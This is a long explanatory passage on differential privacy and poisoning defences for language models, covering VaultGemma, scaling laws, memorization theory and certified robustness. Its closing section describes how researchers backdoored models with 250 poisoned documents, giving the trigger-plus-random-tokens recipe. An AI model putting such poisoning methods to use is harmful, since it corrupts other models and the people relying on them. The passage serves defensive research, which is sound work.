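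The simplest way to adapt partition aggregation to text generation is to let the models vote on every token. If each vote is certified against at least ten changes to the training data, then ten changes cannot alter the text, because the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second in the same context, and so on. But the certificate for the whole text is only as large as the smallest certificate for any of its tokens. In an answer of 200 tokens, a single close vote can reduce it to zero.

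Votes are often close because there are many ways to say the same thing. Suppose 100 models choose the first word of an answer, with 40 votes for "You", 35 for "The" and 5 for a word that begins a harmful instruction. Three changed votes could make "The" win, so the ordinary certificate covers only two, even though an answer that starts with "The" may be just as good.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* therefore distinguishes stability (no token changes) from validity (an attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output). Its method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, certifies validity. In the example, the harmful word trails "You" by 35 votes, so an attacker would need at least 18 changes to put it first. The method extends this from single tokens to sequences, phrases and multi-turn conversations.

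For a certificate of this kind, the developer has to describe the harmful output. This is feasible for a wrong dose, such as 2.3 grams instead of 2.2, but much harder for a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code. The attacker can choose among countless harmful programs, and the developer would have to rule out all of them.

Voting over tokens also takes a lot of compute, because every model in the ensemble has to run for each token of the answer. Each model is trained on only a fraction of the text, so a fact that appears in five documents can reach at most five of 100 models, and the other 95 will usually outvote them. The certificate applies to true and false documents alike, so if an ensemble's wrong answer is certified against 17 changes, adding 17 accurate documents will not correct it.

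## VaultGemma and the cost of private pretraining

DP-SGD produces a single model that runs like any other, so it avoids the extra computation of running an ensemble, but it requires more computation during training. The largest published test is VaultGemma, a language model with about one billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google used DP-SGD for all of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text.

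### The training run

VaultGemma has much the same architecture as Google's Gemma 2 models and learned from the same data, 13 trillion tokens of mainly English web pages, code and scientific articles. *VaultGemma* gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Unit of protection | a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Epsilon | at most 2 |
| Delta | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Expected batch | 517,989 sequences |
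| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier (σ) | 0.614 |
| Hardware | 2,048 TPU v6e chips, Google's own processors |

Multiplied out, that is about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data.

Much of the privacy guarantee comes from uncertainty about which steps used a given sequence. A sequence can move the sum by a whole clipping length, so noise of 0.614 clipping lengths would be too weak to hide it in a single step that certainly included it. But the program draws each batch at random from about 13 billion sequences, so any one sequence has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. Someone who saw every update still would not know which four or so of the 100,000 steps had used it.

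Random draws produce batches of varying size, which work poorly with the hardware. Google therefore padded small batches with blanks and trimmed large ones, using a method whose effect on the privacy guarantee it could calculate. Padding took up less than 2 percent of the batch.

The guarantee limits the effect of blanking out one sequence, so it can be much weaker for a whole document. Google used documents from its better sources more often than others, in some cases up to seven times, but it used most sources fewer than three times. A short document that appears seven times takes up at least seven sequences. Seven sequences together can multiply a probability by up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, compared with 7.4 for one sequence.

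### Why the batch is large and the model small

The noise at each step has one random number for each of VaultGemma's billion parameters, which makes it a vector about 19,400 clipping lengths long. The signal is the sum of the clipped gradients. Even if all the gradients in a batch of 1,024 sequences pointed the same way, the signal would be at most 1,024 clipping lengths long, so the noise would be at least 19 times as long. With 517,989 sequences, the signal can be up to 27 times as long as the noise.

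Real gradients point in partly different directions, so the signal falls well short of that maximum. A model can still learn when the noise is longer than the signal, because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the signal keeps pointing the same way. But the model learns more slowly, and each extra step uses up some of the privacy budget.

Noise is also a bigger problem for larger models, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while clipping limits each example's gradient to the same maximum length regardless of model size. A model 100 times the size of VaultGemma would have a noise vector ten times as long.

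*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) identifies a related problem within single layers. Engineers often tune the learning rate on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and carry it over to a wide one using rules that keep the size of each update steady. When noise makes up most of the update, the useful part shrinks under these rules as the layers get wider. The researchers fixed this by also matching the ratio of noise to signal in every layer, and their learning rates then carried over on several kinds of network, including GPT-2.

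With a fixed amount of compute, a larger batch also requires a smaller model. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, so halving the model size allows a batch twice as large. Google cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens, also to allow larger batches.

### Scaling laws for private training

Google chose VaultGemma's settings using scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out the first detailed scaling laws for private language models in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words.

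In these laws, the loss depends on three quantities:

- the number of parameters;
- the number of training steps;
- the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size.

VaultGemma's noise-batch ratio is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Loss falls with more training steps, quickly at first and then more slowly, and rises with more noise. A larger model helps only if the noise is low enough.

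McKenna and colleagues trained models at 18 noise levels and without noise, then interpolated between the results. A developer can then start from a compute budget, an epsilon and a number of sequences. For every combination of model size, batch size and steps that the compute allows, a privacy calculation gives the necessary noise, and the fitted law gives the predicted loss. The developer picks the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

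The next table shows some of their results. The compute column gives the number of arithmetic operations beyond which more compute hardly lowers the loss.

| Sequences | Epsilon | Compute | Loss | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.81 | 49 million |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 2.15 | 70 million |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 1.66 | 330 million |
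| 1 billion | 4 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.23 | 330 million |

Suppose a developer has ten million sequences and wants ε = 4. The model would reach a loss of 2.81, which means it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. Using more compute alone would barely reduce the loss. If the developer accepts ε = 16 and uses five times as much compute, the number of tokens falls to about nine. With ten times as much data and over 100 times the compute, it falls to about five while ε stays at 4.

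Raising epsilon sixteenfold, to 64, would lower the loss as much as training on ten times as much data. But with epsilon at 64, one sequence could multiply the probability of an outcome by 6 × 10²⁷, so the guarantee would be worthless.

A common rule for non-private training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a good ratio for private training with ε between 1 and 10 is between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma's ratio is about 53,000. For a budget of 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about ten billion for a non-private one. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection, the best settings are not close to those of ordinary training.

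The predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Every test run used batches of 1,024 sequences and made less than one pass over the data. With the best settings in the table's first row, training would go through the ten million sequences about 240 times, and a model learns less from text it has already seen. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their results apply better where each person keeps supplying new text. They also found that the actual batch size had some effect beyond that of the noise-batch ratio, and they could not fully explain why.

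For VaultGemma, Google refined the method by trying seven learning rates and several training lengths for each setting. The predicted loss was within 1 percent of VaultGemma's final loss, though four passes over the data is a much easier case than 240.

Increasing the batch size reduces the noise-batch ratio only up to a point. Each sequence takes part in more steps, so the same epsilon requires more noise, and eventually the noise grows as fast as the batch. McKenna and colleagues cite a rough rule that the turning point is proportional to N√(ε/T), where N is the number of sequences and T the number of steps. For VaultGemma this expression comes to about 57 million, more than 100 times its actual batch size. The rule is too rough to take the figure literally, but it suggests that compute limited the batch size.

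### What VaultGemma can do

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer model of similar size, and with GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | about 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
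| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, many of which appear in only a few training sequences. It answers fewer than a third as many of these questions as Gemma 3, but nearly twice as many as GPT-2. On HellaSwag, which depends more on common sense than on particular facts, VaultGemma is well behind both.

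Some of the other scores are not very informative. VaultGemma barely beats guessing on ARC-Challenge, where GPT-2's score is surprisingly high, above even Gemma 3's. On BoolQ, always answering "yes" would score about 62 percent.

*VaultGemma* reports that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This fairly describes the scores, some of which are above GPT-2's and some below, but it leaves out how much more computing was needed to reach them.

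The difference between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training, either. VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe, so some of the gap would exist without any clipping or noise. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* also compares VaultGemma with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data mixture. The models wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, and an automated checker judged 50.3 percent of Gemma 2's claims correct, compared with 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's. But this Gemma 2 model is about twice as large as VaultGemma, which may explain part of the difference.

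GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent on the same scientific topics, although all the articles date from after its release. VaultGemma was probably trained on the articles, but it did no better.

Comparing models of equal size also understates what a developer gives up by training privately. By the six-operations rule, VaultGemma's training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 1B is a poor substitute for that model in the comparison.

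### Cheaper clipping

That estimate includes only the computation that ordinary training on the same number of tokens would need. DP-SGD also has to compute the length of every example's gradient. With a billion parameters at four bytes each, one gradient takes 4 gigabytes. Google's program processed four sequences per processor core at a time and added up the results of 64 rounds before each update.

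*JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes the software library behind VaultGemma and measures this overhead on a single consumer graphics card. Private training of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, ran at 62 to 75 percent of normal speed. Opacus, an older library, reached about 40 percent of the same baseline on the two smaller transformers.

Errors in private training can go unnoticed because a program that adds too little noise trains smoothly and produces a better model. Many researchers also shuffle their data and read it in order, but calculate the privacy guarantee as if they had drawn each batch at random. This hardly affects accuracy, but it makes the stated epsilon invalid.

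Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced the overhead of private training further in *FlashDP* by clipping each layer's gradients separately and combining the steps into one operation on the graphics processor. On four processors, they trained a Llama model with 13 billion parameters at 90 percent of the speed of non-private training. Their method processes each example faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples that private training needs.

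A popular alternative, ghost clipping, never builds a separate gradient for each example. It calculates each gradient's length from two smaller sets of numbers that training produces anyway, reduces the weight of examples whose gradients are too long, and runs the backward calculation again. Its memory use grows with the square of the sequence length, which is a problem for models that read long texts. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the lengths from about 32 random projections, so memory use grows only in proportion to the sequence length. Fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model this way used up to 40 percent less memory and halved the computation for the largest linear layer, with similar accuracy. An estimate is sometimes too low, which leaves a gradient longer than the limit, so the method needed a new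 privacy proof, under which the amount of noise required changed only slightly.

Design choices that help ordinary models can also hurt private ones. Many language models, including VaultGemma, use one table of parameters both to read tokens and to predict them. The table then receives two gradients, and ghost clipping can miscalculate their combined length if it treats them as separate. If the gradients have lengths 3 and 4 and point in the same direction, their combined length is 7, but ghost clipping calculates 5. With a limit of 1, it would divide the gradient by 5 and leave a length of 1.4, which breaks the privacy guarantee. El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026), in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, gave GPT-2 two separate tables. Private fine-tuning then used over 60 percent less memory with ghost clipping, and accuracy rose by up to 4.7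 percentage points. VaultGemma avoided the error because Google clipped actual gradients, but nobody has tested whether separate tables would have improved the model.

Better optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into updates, might also help. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) compared private versions of several optimizers. On small photographs, Muon, a recent optimizer, had the lowest average loss at almost every batch size, but its lead was usually smaller than the variation between runs. The tests also included a language model, but it had only 30 million parameters.

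### Beyond one billion parameters

When Google released VaultGemma, it described the model as the largest and best open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. That still appears to be true in December 2026. Amer Sinha of Google used VaultGemma as the example of private pretraining in a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026). The 2026 work on clipping and optimizers has made private training more efficient but has not yet produced a larger model.

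There are few estimates of what a larger private model would take. In their paper on scaling laws, McKenna and colleagues suggest that the best way to train a private model with one billion parameters might be to collect data from a billion people, accept ε ≈ 10, and use about 10²³ operations. They note that similar compute without privacy could train a model with about 20 billion parameters on two billion examples. VaultGemma achieved a stricter ε with three times the compute, but its unit of privacy was a sequence, and it had about 13 billion of them. Protecting people or whole documents would leave far fewer units.

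By a crude extrapolation, a model with 100 billion parameters trained at VaultGemma's ratio of tokens to parameters would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ tokens and 3 × 10²⁷ operations, 10,000 times VaultGemma's compute. It would go over VaultGemma's data about 400 times. Each sequence would be used in 100 times as many steps, so keeping epsilon at 2 would require more noise, and therefore even larger batches. The best ratio changes with the budget, and McKenna and colleagues fitted their laws only to models below a billion parameters, so the compute needed could be very different.

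Data may be harder to increase than compute. The scaling laws predict that extra compute hardly improves a private model once it performs as well as its data and epsilon allow. Developers who already train on much of the useful text on the web cannot easily find ten times more. If they raise epsilon instead, they weaken the limit on influence that they wanted.

### Private fine-tuning on a public base

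Most developers who use differential privacy avoid these drawbacks by pretraining a model without it and applying DP-SGD only to fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on more specific data. Fine-tuning needs far fewer examples because the model has already learned the language. Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), private fine-tuning of code models took somewhat more time and energy than ordinary fine-tuning. The increase was not statistically significant, but the test covered only six models.

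*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* shows what a differentially private model keeps and what it fails to learn. GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, was fine-tuned on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles. It then wrote articles about AI products and related topics, most of which its original data could not have covered.

| Fine-tuning | Share of correct claims |
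|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% |

Even ordinary fine-tuning taught the model only a little, and private fine-tuning lost most or all of that gain. But on topics from the original data, private and ordinary fine-tuning did not differ significantly. The model kept its earlier knowledge because private fine-tuning added noise only after the model had learned it.

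A public base model's memorized text and any backdoors can survive private fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* repeats an objection that Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini published in 2024. The base model may already have memorized personal information from the web, and private fine-tuning does not erase it. Anyone who has the parameters can try to extract it. Calling such a model "private" is misleading, because the word applies only to the fine-tuning data.

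The objection matters just as much for poisoning, because a poisoned web page has its full effect during ordinary pretraining, before any private training begins. Private fine-tuning does limit an attacker who can influence only the fine-tuning data, such as a user whose conversations or ratings a company later trains on.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers only its pretraining sequences, and later training on other data cannot weaken it. Google released VaultGemma without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anyone who adds that training in the ordinary way sets no limit on how much the new examples can influence the model.

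## Why limits on rare examples lower accuracy

Better algorithms and more compute might narrow VaultGemma's gap on trivia questions, but perhaps not close it. A model can learn some things only from examples that appear once or twice in its training data, and limiting the influence of one or two examples also limits how well it can learn those things. Feldman (2019) formalized this idea as a theorem in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*

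### The long tail

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of groups, a few common and many rare. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, include sparrows at a feeder, gulls in flight and the occasional kiwi at night. The data have a long tail if the rare groups together make up a large share of the total.

In Feldman's model, everything in a group has the same label, and the learner often cannot infer that label from other groups. The learner also isn't given each group's frequency in advance. A singleton is the only training example from its group.

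Suppose 1,000 equally rare groups together make up 20 percent of test cases. A training set of 5,000 examples would then contain an average of one example per group, but by chance some groups would have none and others several.

| Training examples from a group | Number of groups | Share of test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 368 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 184 | 3.7% |
| 3 or more | 80 | 1.6% |

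If there are so many possible labels that guessing almost never works, every learner fails on the groups it has not seen. A learner that ignores singletons also fails on the groups in the second row, which raises its errors from 7.4 to 14.7 percent of test cases.

The learner cannot memorize only the useful singletons. Suppose the training set also contains 368 oddities, such as a badly blurred photograph, from groups so rare that they will almost never come up again. Memorizing these is useless, but the learner cannot tell them from the useful singletons, since each appears once and resembles nothing else. It has to memorize all 736 to gain the 7.4 points. It even has to memorize wrong labels, as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other.

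In simplified form, Feldman's bound is

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where τ is the average share of test cases that come from a group with one training example. With the oddities included, τ is 0.01 percent, and 736 times 0.01 percent is again 7.4 percent. The full theorem adds similar terms for groups with two or more examples.

Feldman also calculates the loss of accuracy for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, about 17 percent of the examples are singletons. If there are ten classes, the minimum error is about 15 percent, and a learner that merely guesses on singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

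Most of this loss in accuracy comes from groups that each make up about one in n of the data, where n is the number of training examples. More common groups supply plenty of training examples, and much rarer ones hardly ever appear in a test. If no group's frequency is near one in n, ignoring singletons barely lowers accuracy.

### What a privacy guarantee rules out

Feldman measures label memorization, which is how much adding an example to the training data raises the probability that the model predicts that example's label. A model can memorize a label in this sense without being able to reproduce the example.

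Differential privacy directly limits label memorization. Suppose one training example contains the answer to a question, and the rest of the data leave m answers equally likely. A model trained with differential privacy then gives the right answer with a probability of at most e^ε/m + δ, averaged over the possible answers. Group privacy extends the limit to answers that appear in several examples. The table shows the limits for ε = 2 and a negligible δ.

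| Examples containing the answer | 10 possible answers | 1,000 possible answers | 100,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| 2 | 98% | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| 3 | over 99% | 40% | 0.4% |
| 4 | over 99% | over 99% | 3% |

The guarantee therefore restricts learning much more for names, dates and quantities than for a choice among ten classes. These are only upper limits, and a model trained with DP-SGD may learn much less than they allow.

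### Memorized photographs

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. They wanted to know how much each training image raised a model's accuracy on each test image. Removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs.

Instead, they trained each model on a random 70 percent of the data. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained 4,000 models, so about 2,800 were trained on any given image and 1,200 were not. If 70 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second classified a test image correctly, the training image had an influence of 0.3 on that test image. They could reuse the same models for every pair of images. An image's influence on itself is its memorization score.

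On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32 percent of training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

That difference is modest, and individual pairs of training and test images provide better evidence. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on only one training image. Retraining without the training images in these pairs, at most 2 percent of the data, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. As the theory predicts, the memorized images had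 mainly helped the model classify a few similar test images.

Some of the pairs were near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs, which exaggerates the benefit of memorization. However, Feldman and Zhang found that these were mostly pairs with an influence above 0.4, and more than 80 percent of all pairs were below that. They found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that vary much less. This fits an earlier result that Feldman cites, in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 percent on MNIST but from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

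As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained a network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on the random subsets. This found 38 memorized images, while retraining whole networks had found 18,099, because most memorization had already happened in the earlier layers. An experiment that applies private training only to a network's final layers may therefore greatly underestimate how much accuracy would drop if the whole network were trained privately.

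These experiments are now six years old and used only images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites research on language as further support.

### Memorizing irrelevant details

A model may need to store much more than labels. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) studies a task in which every example is a list of d zeros and ones that belongs to a group. Lists in the same group have the same values at a few positions, and the rest are random. The learner must identify which group a new list belongs to.

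Suppose the only example from one group is 10110100, and the group fixes just the third and fifth positions. The learner cannot tell which positions matter, so it has to remember all eight. If it also had a second example, such as 00100111, it could rule out the first, fourth, seventh and eighth positions, where the two examples differ.

Brown and colleagues prove that when many examples are singletons, every learner whose error is close to the lowest possible must store a constant fraction of the information in its training data, including many irrelevant details. In a second task, modelled on predicting the next word, such a learner must store nearly everything about a large subset of the examples. They also trained simple classifiers on artificial data from the first task, and an attacker could recover more than 97 percent of the singletons' bits on average by querying them.

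At ε = 2 with a negligible δ, a differentially private model can store only a few bits per example about which data it saw, but the tasks require an amount that grows with the length of the examples. Brown and colleagues show that the conflict remains even if ε grows with the logarithm of the dataset size, and an ε that large gives far too little privacy to be useful.

More data can remove the conflict between these limits and accuracy if the number of groups stays fixed. With 1,000 equally common groups, 14,000 examples would almost certainly leave no group with only one example. But a larger collection of text also covers new people, places and events, so it may still contain many facts that appear only once.

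The proofs also assume that groups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images. In practice, a model that has learned how most drugs of one type behave can often make a good guess about a rare one. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their results to hold without the independence assumption, but according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

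### Unequal losses

Feldman's theory predicts that limiting memorization will reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one of his calculations, a population has two parts with equally varied data, but one supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Limiting label memorization to one half raises the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger part and 3.5 in the smaller.

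Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found a much larger difference when they reduced the number of handwritten 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each of the other digits.

| Training | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 97% |
| Private, ε = 6.23 | 98% | 77% |

A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, compared with about 28 of each other digit. In ordinary training, larger gradients partly made up for the shortage of 8s. The gradients for 8s at first had an average length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the other digits. Clipping removed that advantage, and the noise then hid much of the 8s' remaining influence. With clipping or noise alone, accuracy on 8s was 93 percent. With only 50 training images of 8s, the private model could not learn the digit at any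 epsilon below 10.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns in other tasks. Private training lowered accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned faces when darker-skinned faces made up 500 of 30,000 training images. It also lowered accuracy more for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets when there were 1,000 of them among 61,000. They also used private training on a small language model of Reddit posts. It predicted the next word correctly more than 18 percent of the time, close to the ordinary model's 18.3 percent, but it used fewer different words. Common words account for most correct predictions, so the smaller vocabulary had little effect on overall accuracy.

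Small groups do not always lose the most accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that on two datasets about people, private training did not consistently reduce accuracy more for the minority group. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy than women, although the ordinary model was already less accurate for women. The complexity of a group's data seems to matter as well as its size. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's tests on wildlife photographs, for instance, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare.

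A developer can reduce the gap in accuracy by sampling small groups more often. In *What You See is What You Get* (2022), this narrowed the gap on photographs of faces by 40 to 60 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by about 8 points. But the developer has to know which groups exist and which examples belong to them. Sampling a group more often also gives more influence to any poisoned examples in it.

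### Resisting poison and fitting the data

Razmi and colleagues found that private training almost entirely blocked a backdoor planted with about 500 photographs. In contrast, the private model trained with only 500 handwritten 8s still recognized 77 percent of 8s. This suggests that private training may suppress a backdoor more than a legitimate pattern with a similar number of examples. The comparison is loose, though, because the two experiments used different images and values of epsilon, and Razmi and colleagues started from a network already trained on other photographs.

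The trade-off is easier to prove for single examples. Some defences against poisoning guarantee that changing one training example never changes the probability of any prediction by more than a fixed amount, γ. This limit applies to honest examples as well as poisoned ones, so, as Feldman points out, the learner cannot memorize any label by more than γ.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies a different defence, which penalizes a model if small changes to an input sharply change its loss. Backdoors depend on this sensitivity because a small trigger has to change the model's answer. The proof is for kernel ridge regression, which makes predictions from a new input's similarity to the training examples and can serve as a model of very wide neural networks. As the penalty grows, the method has less freedom to fit its training data, so its error on those data rises.

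In one experiment, Granziol trained a deep network to classify small photographs, 2 percent of which had an L-shaped trigger and a wrong label.

| Penalty strength | 90 passes through the data: accuracy / attack success | 450 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% / 82.1% | 84.2% / 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% / 72.0% | 82.3% / 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% / 6.6% | 79.1% / 70.7% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack, but accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Longer training recovered 3.9 of those points, but the attack then worked 71 percent of the time. The middle penalty had given almost the same accuracy and attack success after only 90 passes. Elsewhere in the table, longer training improved the results slightly. With attack success at about 82 percent, accuracy was 82.3 percent after 450 passes and 80.9 percent after 90.

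Granziol's theorem covers one penalty and one type of model, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that no defence can eliminate poisoning without sacrificing a model's expressive power. The theorem also concerns fit to the training data, which can get worse without lowering accuracy on new inputs. The size of the trade-off also varies, and it was small in the digit experiments of Du and colleagues.

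### Rare facts in language models

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* is the most direct recent test of private training on rare facts. The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass, so the model saw it between 15 and 900 times in total. They measured the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, both for a GPT-2 that had already learned English and for one that started from random parameters.

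They conclude that real facts are unlikely to appear often enough for a model to learn them from private fine-tuning with a meaningful guarantee, and that private pretraining requires considerably more repetitions. The test used a small model and only five facts at each frequency. The number of repetitions needed also depends on how strong the noise is relative to the batch, so it would be different for VaultGemma, which did learn some trivia.

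Ordinary language models also recall substantially fewer facts that are rare in the training data, and larger models still have a significant gap between common and rare knowledge, according to earlier research described in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can often lower its loss more by predicting a common, generic continuation than by predicting the rare correct name. Clipping or noise is therefore not always the cause when a private model fails on a rare fact. To measure how much private training adds to these failures, researchers need to compare it with ordinary training on the same facts.

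### Useful facts and harmful ones

Clipping and noise apply the same limit to every example regardless of its content, so they cannot block a dangerous fact while letting the model learn a useful one that is equally rare. Suppose three training sequences mention a rare drug interaction that doctors need to know, and three others give a rare technical detail that would help someone build a weapon. If a question about either fact has 100,000 possible answers, a model trained with ε = 2 gives the correct answer with a probability of at most 0.4 percent.

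How often a fact appears in training data depends on how much people write about it, which is an unreliable guide to its value. A treatment for a rare disease may appear in only two papers, while a dangerous procedure may be in many textbooks. An attacker can also repeat a false claim on purpose. One defense of limits on rare examples is that useful facts are usually repeated, which is true of much everyday knowledge. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) also found that increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words improved models' understanding of rare words, even without making the models larger.

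A developer could deliberately repeat trusted documents, much as Google sampled its better sources more often for VaultGemma. With 1,000 possible answers and ε = 2, four copies remove almost all of the formal limit, although the noise may still keep the model from learning the fact. But the developer then has to decide which sources to trust, and will also repeat any poison they contain.

Another reply is that a model does not need to store rare facts if it can retrieve documents when someone asks a question. This works best for isolated facts, such as a date or a dosage, and it lets the developer control who can look up dangerous material. But the model still has to understand what it retrieves, and VaultGemma's BoolQ score is no evidence that it can answer questions about a passage. A larger private model, or one trained to follow instructions, might do better.

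Looking up facts one at a time may also fail to replace what a model gains from learning them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. Retrieval also gives attackers another way to influence answers, because a single false page can affect an answer as soon as the system retrieves it, however the model was trained. The developer can at least delete such a page without retraining the model.

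## 250 poisoned documents and the limits of a privacy guarantee

The protection against poisoning that a developer gets by accepting lower accuracy on rare facts depends on how many documents an attacker needs. Researchers who poisoned the pretraining data of language models used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1 percent. Under that assumption, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion tokens, and more for a larger model trained on more text.

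*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest pretraining experiment of its kind up to then. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size tested.

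### 72 models and one trigger

The attack taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining or as soon as it ended. A backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests is harder to study, because it shows up only after further training has taught the model to refuse them.

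They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model's training data contained more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

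| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The researchers tested each model by giving it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 for every model size. Anthropic's charts show increases of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed for every model size.

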